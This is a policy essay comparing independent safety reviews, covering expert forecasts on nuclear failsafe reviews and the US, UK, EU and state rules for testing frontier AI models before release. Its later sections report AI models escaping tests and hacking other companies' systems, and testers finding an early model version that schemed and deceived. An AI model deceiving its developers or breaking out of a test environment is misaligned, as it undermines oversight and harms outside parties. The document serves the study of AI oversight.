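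Evidence about how reviewers behave should carry over better. The auditors in Gujarat reported less pollution when factories chose and paid them, and drug regulators seem to make worse decisions when they hurry. Neither problem depends on the harm being common, and both could be worse for rare catastrophes because reviewers get little feedback. A drug reviewer's mistake typically comes to light within a few years, but a reviewer who wrongly approves a reactor design may never find out.

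Reliance on later correction is the part of drug regulation that applies least well to high-risk technologies. The FDA can approve a drug after testing it on 1,000 people partly because it can add a warning or withdraw the drug when problems appear. If the first serious failure could be the catastrophe, reviewers have to find the flaw beforehand or learn about it from near misses. They would also have less evidence than a drug trial provides, since nobody can run a trial of accidental nuclear war.

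These studies give good reason to expect that competent outside reviewers reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they cannot show by how much, so any figure for the reduction has to come from expert judgement.

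## What experts forecast nuclear failsafe reviews would achieve

Nobody has measured how much failsafe reviews reduce the risk of nuclear war, but in 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, working with Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, asked 151 people to estimate it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median nuclear expert expected reviews by every nuclear-armed state to cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a median estimate of 10%.

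### How the researchers collected the forecasts

The study began with 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Experts needed five years of work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The first survey, in spring 2024, covered the risk of nuclear war and the events that might change it. The second, that summer, covered policies. All but three participants completed both. The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, so the answers are more considered than those in an opinion poll.

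Williams and colleagues defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more nuclear incidents that kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%.

Participants then estimated the risk again, assuming that governments had adopted a particular policy. They had to count only the effects of the policy itself. For example, an arms treaty might be a sign that two countries were getting on better, and participants had to leave out any reduction in the risk of war that came from the better relations rather than the treaty.

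### The policy as participants read it

Under the policy, all nine nuclear-armed states would examine how they might use nuclear weapons by accident or by mistake, including through false alarms, technical malfunctions and human error. Each government would plan how to reduce the risks it found and produce a report by 1 January 2026. Governments would focus on changes they could make alone, and propose joint measures to other governments where necessary.

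The description mentioned the independent American review of 2022–24 as background, but it did not require other countries to use outside reviewers. It also did not require governments to publish their findings or carry out their plans. One participant found the word "independent" ambiguous and took it to mean people outside the organisation that runs nuclear command and control. Others may have pictured a purely internal review, so the forecasts may have differed partly because participants were judging different policies.

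### The forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts, with the range covering the middle half of each group in brackets.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 1% (0.15–2.3%) |
| Cut in that risk if all nuclear-armed states hold reviews | 20% (6–39%) | 10% (2–25%) |
| Chance that they all do | 15% (10–30%) | 7% (3.5–16%) |
| Chance that they all do if a non-profit gets $500 million to promote reviews | 30% (15–50%) | 10% (5–23%) |

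For the last two rows, Williams and colleagues moved the deadline back three years, to the start of 2029.

The experts disagreed widely about how much reviews would reduce risk. A quarter of them expected a reduction of 39% or more, while 22% expected no effect. Superforecasters were more likely to think reviews would help, with only 5% expecting no effect, but they usually expected a smaller reduction than the experts did.

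In the published results, nobody forecast that reviews would increase the risk, partly because Williams and colleagues treated such forecasts as probable errors and dropped them unless the participant's written reasons showed that they meant it. They also discarded every policy-effect forecast from 12 experts and one superforecaster who had made repeated errors. But reviews could conceivably increase the risk if they reassured a government into taking more chances, as the US Air Force did with its turn-back rule for bombers.

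### Comparison with other policies

Besides failsafe reviews, participants considered five other general policies, and each also saw three about a particular region. They then ranked all nine by how much they would like a non-profit to receive $500 million to promote each one.

| Policy | Median cut in risk: experts | Median cut in risk: superforecasters | Experts ranking it in their top three for funding | Superforecasters doing so |
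|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 70% | 77% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 61% | 62% |
| Shared limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command and control | 20% | 7% | 52% | 46% |
| Ratifying the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 28% | 26% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 11% | 18% |
| Treaty against making new material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 17% | 18% |

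Both groups' favourite was the communications network, which would let leaders talk directly during a crisis even if ordinary communications were damaged. Sceptics replied that some governments already ignore the hotlines they have. The median expert gave the network and the reviews each a 15% chance of adoption, but expected that spending $500 million would raise it to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews.

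The experts expected all six general policies together to halve the risk. If the policies worked independently, the experts' median estimates for each one would combine to a cut of about 65%. The experts may therefore have thought that the policies overlap, which is plausible, since a false alarm is less dangerous if leaders can call one another. The superforecasters, by contrast, expected a 42% cut from the whole package, more than the 36% that their estimates for each policy would give on the same assumption.

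### Participants' reasons

Participants who expected reviews to help a lot thought governments would find weaknesses in their equipment and improve how they make decisions in a crisis. Better decisions might prevent some deliberate escalation as well as mistakes. One participant worried about states that plan to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, because an intruder might be able to make such a state believe it was under attack.

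Some participants also argued that reviews by every nuclear power would be a sign of better cooperation. Reviews might build some trust by themselves, but the forecasts were supposed to leave out any friendlier relations that had made the reviews possible. If participants counted those relations, their forecasts of the reviews' effect would be too high.

Sceptics mainly objected that a catastrophe is much more likely to start with a deliberate decision, which a review of accidents and false alarms would do little to prevent. They also said that nuclear-armed states already check their own systems, and that some governments would do a poor job of a formal review.

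One sceptic thought that reviews would mainly prevent limited incidents, such as India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan in 2022. But another participant noted that India had not used its hotline to warn Pakistan, and expected a more aggressive response if a similar accident happened again, so even a limited accident between nuclear powers can be dangerous.

Participants who thought governments would adopt the policy called it uncontroversial, since nobody has to give up any weapons. They thought that if the United States and France went first, others might follow to avoid looking irresponsible. The pessimists doubted that North Korea would take part, or that Israel would, since it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. They also thought governments would worry about exposing secrets and see no reason to act without a serious scare.

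Participants also disagreed about whether more funding would help. Some thought a well-funded non-profit could organise workshops, offer technical help and lobby governments. But one wrote that "no nation will outsource a detailed review of their nuclear weapons systems", and others thought that any state that wanted a review would pay for it anyway.

### What the medians imply

According to the experts' medians, reviews would cut the risk by a fifth of 5%, or one percentage point, leaving 4%. Funding would make reviews 15 percentage points more likely, so its effect on the overall risk would be:

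(30% − 15%) × 1 percentage point = 0.15 percentage points

According to the superforecasters' medians, reviews would cut the risk by a tenth of 1%, or 0.1 percentage points. The effect of the funding would be:

(10% − 7%) × 0.1 percentage points = 0.003 percentage points

The superforecasters' estimate is fifty times smaller than the experts'. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe was a fifth as likely, expected reviews to cut the risk by half as much, and thought the money would raise the chance of adoption by a fifth as much. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreements about the danger of nuclear war and the influence of a non-profit, and only a factor of two comes from disagreement about how much reviews reduce risk.

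Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, because the person with the median view on one question may have an unusual view on another. Suppose three people make these forecasts:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Cut from reviews | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Second person | 5% | 20% | 1 |
| Third person | 20% | 0% | 0 |

Multiplying the median risk of 5% by the median cut of 20% gives a reduction of one percentage point, but the median of the three people's individual reductions is only 0.5 percentage points.

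The same thing happened in the study. When Williams and colleagues calculated the reduction for each expert separately, the median was 0.5 percentage points instead of one. The median expert also thought funding would make adoption 1.5 times as likely, although the group's median probability of adoption doubled, from 15% to 30%. With these figures, the value of funding falls to about 0.04 percentage points for the experts and stays at about 0.003 for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate is then about thirteen times the superforecasters', down from fifty times.

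Medians also give little weight to the highest forecasts. A quarter of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 18.5% or higher, and if they are right, reviews could be worth far more than either calculation suggests.

The calculations also leave out partial success. If eight countries held reviews and North Korea refused, the policy would count as a failure, even though eight arsenals might be safer. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness for another reason. They asked about wars that kill more than 10 million people, but a nuclear war could kill many times that number, and preventing the worst wars would probably account for much of the benefit.

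### Why the two groups expect different effects

One way to see what lies behind a forecast of 20% or 10% is to divide the effect of a review into three factors:

cut in risk = share of the risk that comes from accidents and mistakes × chance that the review finds the flaw × chance that the government fixes it

If half the risk came from accidents and mistakes, reviews found 60% of the dangerous flaws, and governments fixed two-thirds of those, the risk would fall by 20%.

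Williams and colleagues did not ask about these factors separately, but the first survey provides some evidence on the first factor. It distinguished three types of nuclear detonation outside tests. In an accidental detonation, safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without any order from leaders. In an inadvertent one, leaders wrongly believe they are under attack and launch what they think is a counterattack. In a deliberate one, leaders attack with an accurate understanding of the situation.

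The median participant in each group thought that an accidental detonation by 2030 would not change the chance of a catastrophe. Some thought it would lower the risk by frightening governments into being more careful. Reviews would therefore have to reduce the risk of catastrophe mainly by preventing inadvertent launches, and the groups disagreed strongly about how likely those are.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
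|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a deliberate detonation by 2030 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Inadvertent share of the two | 57% | 17% |
| Share of inadvertent risk that reviews must remove to produce the forecast cut | 35% | 60% |

The experts thought an inadvertent detonation was slightly more likely than a deliberate one, while the superforecasters thought it was a fifth as likely. This difference alone could explain why the superforecasters expected less from reviews. If reviews removed 35% of the inadvertent risk, the total risk would fall by 20% on the experts' estimates and by 6% on the superforecasters'.

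The superforecasters actually forecast 10%, so they don't seem to have had less faith in the reviews themselves. They may have expected reviews to prevent some deliberate attacks too, by improving decisions in a crisis. It isn't possible to tell from these figures, because they are again medians and they cover detonations by 2030, most of which might kill far fewer than 10 million people. Both groups also thought that a deliberate detonation would raise the risk of catastrophe more than an inadvertent one. Allowing for that lowers the inadvertent share to about 49% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, which makes their disagreement larger.

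There is less evidence about the other two factors, how much reviewers would find and how well governments would fix it. Reviewers will find less if a government has already fixed the obvious flaws, and outsiders can't check whether it has. The Pentagon was slow to act on its 2014 nuclear reviews even though auditors were tracking its progress, and governments without such auditors might do worse.

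A review that aims to prevent catastrophe should therefore focus on warning systems and the advice leaders receive. Safer warheads would still save lives, but according to these forecasts they would do little to prevent a large war.

### How far to trust the forecasts

None of the 151 participants lived in Russia, China, North Korea or Israel, which have four of the nine nuclear arsenals. Participants particularly doubted that some of these countries would agree to reviews. Williams and colleagues conducted the survey only in English and acknowledge that they had few participants from eastern Europe and East Asia. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, and few had government experience, so many probably had to guess how well secret safeguards already work.

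The researchers also sought experts from organisations that study or campaign on nuclear risk, including NTI, the main advocate of failsafe reviews. People who work on reducing a danger may tend to think that it is large and that policies can reduce it. However, Williams and colleagues found no clear link between the kind of organisation experts worked for and how much they expected the general policies to reduce risk. Experts with more years of experience tended to expect smaller reductions.

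Superforecasters have a better record, but most of the evidence for it comes from questions about the next one to six months. Nobody knows whether their skill extends to a question about the next twenty years. In Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025), panellists from three of the network's partner forecasting organisations said that superforecasters stand out for careful reasoning and calibration, not for knowledge of the subject. (A well-calibrated forecaster's 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time.) The panellists thought that combining both groups' strengths usually gives the best guidance. That seems reasonable, but simply averaging 20% and 10% would hide the disagreement about how wars start.

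Waiting until 2045 will do little to show which forecast was better. If there is no catastrophe by then, that will fit both, because the experts implied a 95% chance of it and the superforecasters 99%. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but that was the most likely outcome even if 20% was exactly right. The effect of reviews is even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same decades with and without them.

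Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the experts' median forecasts, because people who do this well may also be more accurate about real events. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the experts' median for a catastrophe by 2045, but experts were better on questions about events before 2030. Neither group's skill at these predictions was significantly linked to its views on how well policies would work, so the results give no reason to prefer the higher or the lower forecasts for reviews.

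The 20% figure is the middle of a wide range of guesses, and it applies only if all nine nuclear-armed states hold reviews. A review in one country would probably achieve much less, because participants thought a catastrophe could start in several places. An American review, for example, would not change India's or Pakistan's warning systems. Open Nuclear Network's online summary of the results, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, attributes the largest share of the risk, 26%, to a conflict between Russia and NATO, but 20% to the Korean Peninsula and 19% to India and Pakistan.

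## The rules for reviewing frontier AI models before release

Governments own the nuclear weapons that failsafe reviews cover, but private companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A government that wants to examine one before release needs the company's agreement or a law that compels it. As of December 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union do not require an independent reviewer to approve a frontier model before its release. The three differ in what their reviewers can see and in what they can do about a model they consider dangerous.

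### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

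Under the order, the NSA and two other departments develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold. The head of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. A company can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early.

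The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access would start in early September at the earliest. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The rules for nuclear-powered spacecraft have a similar weakness in principle, since they count only certain hazards, but those rules are public, so anyone can object that something is missing.

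Handing over a model is voluntary, but companies cannot refuse a designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also thinks developers have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for designating a model. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

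There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A company could train a model on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and detailed questions about hacking might help hackers. These reasons apply less to the threshold itself. The Pentagon, for example, publishes its limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation but does not publish instructions for causing one.

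Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, mandatory licensing would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The NSA does not depend on AI companies for its budget, its staff's careers or its appointments, so it is independent of them in most of the ways that matter. But it has its own interest in models that are good at hacking. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency that decides whether a model is dangerous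 may therefore also want to use it. This could affect what the agency does with a flaw or a new hacking technique it finds, even if it doesn't make the tests less accurate.

### The unpublished framework

The order required officials to design a framework by 1 August setting out the details of the voluntary arrangement. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House staff went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

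The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official says the government does not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it is unclassified. Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

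According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't define either of those criteria. (A closed model runs on its developer's computers, while an open model can be downloaded and run by anyone.) During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on who may use it and detailed logs of everyone who does. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

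Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes the test results more relevant, because further training can change what a model does. But, as is usually the case with late review, a reviewer who finds a serious problem has to ask for a delay rather than a design change.

The framework leaves out open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release, so it does not cover the most capable Chinese models, many of which are open. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defends this. He describes the framework as a way for companies to cooperate with the government before release, and thinks it was never the right tool for Chinese models. An unnamed source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting the government's favor, which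 China does not care about. These are fair points about Chinese companies, but they do not explain why the framework excludes American open models. Their developers could submit them before release as easily as anyone else, and the need for review is greater because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

It is also unclear what happens if the reviewers need more than 30 days. Tech Policy Press complains that the government has not defined when that period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it ends. Companies cannot plan a release without knowing how long the review will last, and a reviewer who finds something alarming on day 29 has no stated power to ask for more time.

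In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all models, but would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public therefore cannot tell how many frontier models go through the review. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that major developers might decline to participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provides no new money.

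### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested AI models before release. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

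Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. A normal version may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

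The executive order gave CAISI a much smaller part. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop the tests and the framework, and they need only consult the Commerce Department. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, though it was expected to keep evaluating models internally. Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, writes that some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

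CAISI's position had already weakened. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took the description of the latest testing agreements off its website without explanation.

Removing Burns could be defended as protecting the review's independence, since Burns would have been reviewing a former employer. But Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A reviewer who can be removed within days is not independent of the government, even if they are independent of the companies.

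Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish again where possible. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argues that open results help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid them. He also supported the NSA's involvement because of its cybersecurity expertise. The NSA could handle classified tests while CAISI publishes whatever is safe to publish.

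### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Several critics argue that the American system is voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the argument most fully. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally restrict who may receive a technology abroad, but Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it was so difficult to cut off only those covered by the controls, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed.

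Conner concludes that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without authority from Congress. Criticism also comes from the right, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Its author called the order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and by late June considered that prediction confirmed. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) is more cautious, saying only that the voluntary process "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

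The administration can reply that no law stops a company from releasing a model without review. The export controls also came from a different authority, and the government could have used them without the order. OpenAI agreed to the request but could in theory have refused.

This reply is correct about the law but does not describe the choice a company faces. A company that has just seen the government force a rival's product off the market has good reason to agree to a request to wait. The system therefore has some of the force of a licence, but it lacks most of what makes licensing predictable, such as a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. A reactor company that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turns down knows which requirement it failed to meet and can go to court. An AI company that delays a launch at officials' request may have nothing to challenge, because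 the decision was its own.

Whether this makes releases safer depends on how good the government's reasons are, which outsiders cannot see. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly that officials could use the same power to favour a political ally or punish an enemy. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the worry is realistic even if security was the only motive in June.

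### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It was the first government body of its kind. Transformer describes it as the government's main office for overseeing frontier AI, in contrast to its sidelined American counterpart.

The institute tests models with the developers' consent. It has no legal power to demand a model, delay its release or punish a company that refuses to cooperate. Its staff look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, tell the developer what they find, and publish some of the results, but they do not certify models as safe.

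The institute's civil servants depend on the companies for evidence, though not for pay. A company that disliked a harsh public report could give the institute less time with its next model, or a version that is harder to test. Nobody has shown that this affects what the institute publishes, but a power to require access would remove the worry. But the voluntary arrangement has let the institute start work without waiting for Parliament and adjust its tests as models change.

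A further difficulty is that the American order asks companies to let the United States test a model before any other trusted partner does. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes this as an exclusive American preview. In 2024 the British institute and the predecessor of CAISI jointly tested two new models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If the United States now has sole access to a model for 30 days close to its release, the British testers may get it only in the last days before launch, or afterwards.

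It is unclear how strictly the American government will apply this. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), nobody outside the process knew in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the British government did not answer questions about it. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The best-known frontier developers are American, so an independent British review depends heavily on whether they can share their models with Britain.

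### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has much stronger legal powers than either country, but it mostly uses them after release. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

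The number of calculations is a crude measure of a model's danger, because a more efficient method can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing. But as with the amount of plutonium on a spacecraft, the developer knows the figure in advance and an outsider can estimate it, which is not true of the American test.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025 adds a duty to use outside evaluators, which the Act itself does not require. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, or show it another way. Most leading American developers signed, although xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused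 to sign.

Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- the company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process;
- the company has searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find a qualified evaluator.

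Both exceptions are reasonable, but both could be abused. The first avoids using up scarce evaluators on every small update, but, as in other industries, the developer is the first to judge that an update is no riskier. The second is reasonable because few people can test a frontier model for abilities such as helping with a biological weapon, but it also gives a company little reason to help more people learn how to do this testing.

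The company also chooses its evaluators. In the Gujarat trial, factories that picked and paid their own auditors got far too many clean reports, and the code does not require evaluators to be assigned at random or paid from a central fund. AI evaluators have somewhat different incentives, because their reputations depend on finding problems and the Commission can repeat their work, but a company that receives a harsh report can still choose a different evaluator next time.

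The company then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, similar to a safety case, including why it considers the risks acceptable and any reports from outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the market, but in some cases the company can send an interim report and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to read the company's argument before the public starts using the model.

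### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if its independent scientific advisers raise an alarm. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

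A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The possibility of such a large fine gives the Commission a great deal of influence even over companies it never fines. But no developer has to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked into other companies' systems.

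Those who think it does not can point to the Act's wording, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Lawmakers wanted researchers to be able to experiment without completing the paperwork for a product.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A model that accidentally breaks out of a simulated environment and reaches another company's servers does not fit that definition well, even though those servers are a real-world setting.

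The Commission's better argument is that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if the law covered nothing before release. The Commission could therefore argue that once a model is on the market, its developer must account for how it handled the risks while building it. This reading would let the Commission examine a past test that went wrong, but would not clearly let it intervene in an ongoing test or act on a model that the company never releases. Only the EU's courts can settle how the law applies before release.

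A pre-deployment review would ideally cover this period. A company can use an unreleased model inside its own business for months, which can cause harm even if no customer ever sees the model. The American order has the same gap, because its 30 days depend on a planned release to trusted partners.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their safety work rather than undergo a review. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

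These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company can comply by stating that none did, though this might embarrass it.

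California's law also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Similar protection could have helped the Boeing representatives who had doubts about MCAS. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a large developer. The law doesn't give anyone the power to block a release.

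In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law largely follows California's and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations.

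The ban would have set a standard without naming a reviewer. The company would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and a court might have disagreed after the harm had occurred.

### What companies have promised

Before any of these laws took effect, leading AI companies had promised outside review. Seven of them told the White House in July 2023 that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

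Companies then wrote their own policies, which leave them wide discretion. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company works with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and if suitable testing is available and feasible. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company's leadership decides.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts without major conflicts of interest review them with few or no redactions. It also dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The new policy lets outsiders see more of the company's reasoning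 but gives them less assurance that the company will stop if the findings are bad.

California has made such promises somewhat harder to break, because a large developer now has to comply with the framework it publishes. But the developer may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company that promises outside testing "when feasible" is much harder to fine for skipping it than one that promises it for every model.

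### The regimes compared

| | Trigger | Reviewer | Evidence | Power to stop release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Score on a classified hacking test; closed models only | NSA and other officials | The model, for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None in the order; export controls can have that effect | Neither the threshold nor the framework |
| United Kingdom | Agreement with the company | AI Security Institute | Whatever access the company grants | None | Some test results |
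| European Union | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, or designation | Evaluators the company chooses; the Commission can do its own evaluation | The company's report; the Commission can demand the model and source code | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Company summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| California, and New York from 2027 | More than 10²⁶ training calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | None required | The company's framework and risk summaries | None | Framework and a report on each new model |
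| Company policies | The company's own thresholds | Evaluators the company chooses | Whatever access the company grants | The company decides | The company decides |

A developer can be subject to all five at once. It might give a new American model to the NSA and outside evaluators in September, then send its report to Brussels and publish its Californian summary on launch day in November. These reviews could complement one another, since a hacking specialist at the NSA and a biological weapons expert elsewhere are unlikely to have the same blind spots. But the NSA's results are secret, so the other reviewers cannot compare their findings with them or learn which dangers the NSA did not test for.

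The European power to recall a model is the strongest in the table. It works well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can switch the model off within hours. Recalling an open model would remove the official download page but leave every existing copy in use. Only a review before release could prevent harm from an open model, and the one government programme with a set period for such reviews excludes open models.

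## What reviews of AI models have caught and missed

Outside testers found deception, security flaws and dangerous hacking skills in frontier models in 2025 and 2026, and developers fixed some of these problems. But the most serious known incidents happened during testing. In the worst incident, a model that its developer never planned to release caused most of the damage.

### Published assessments

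In spring 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its safety report on the model. It attributed the results mostly to a fault that made the early version too ready to follow harmful instructions, and released a later version after more training. Because Apollo had tested a different version from the one customers received, outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix had worked.

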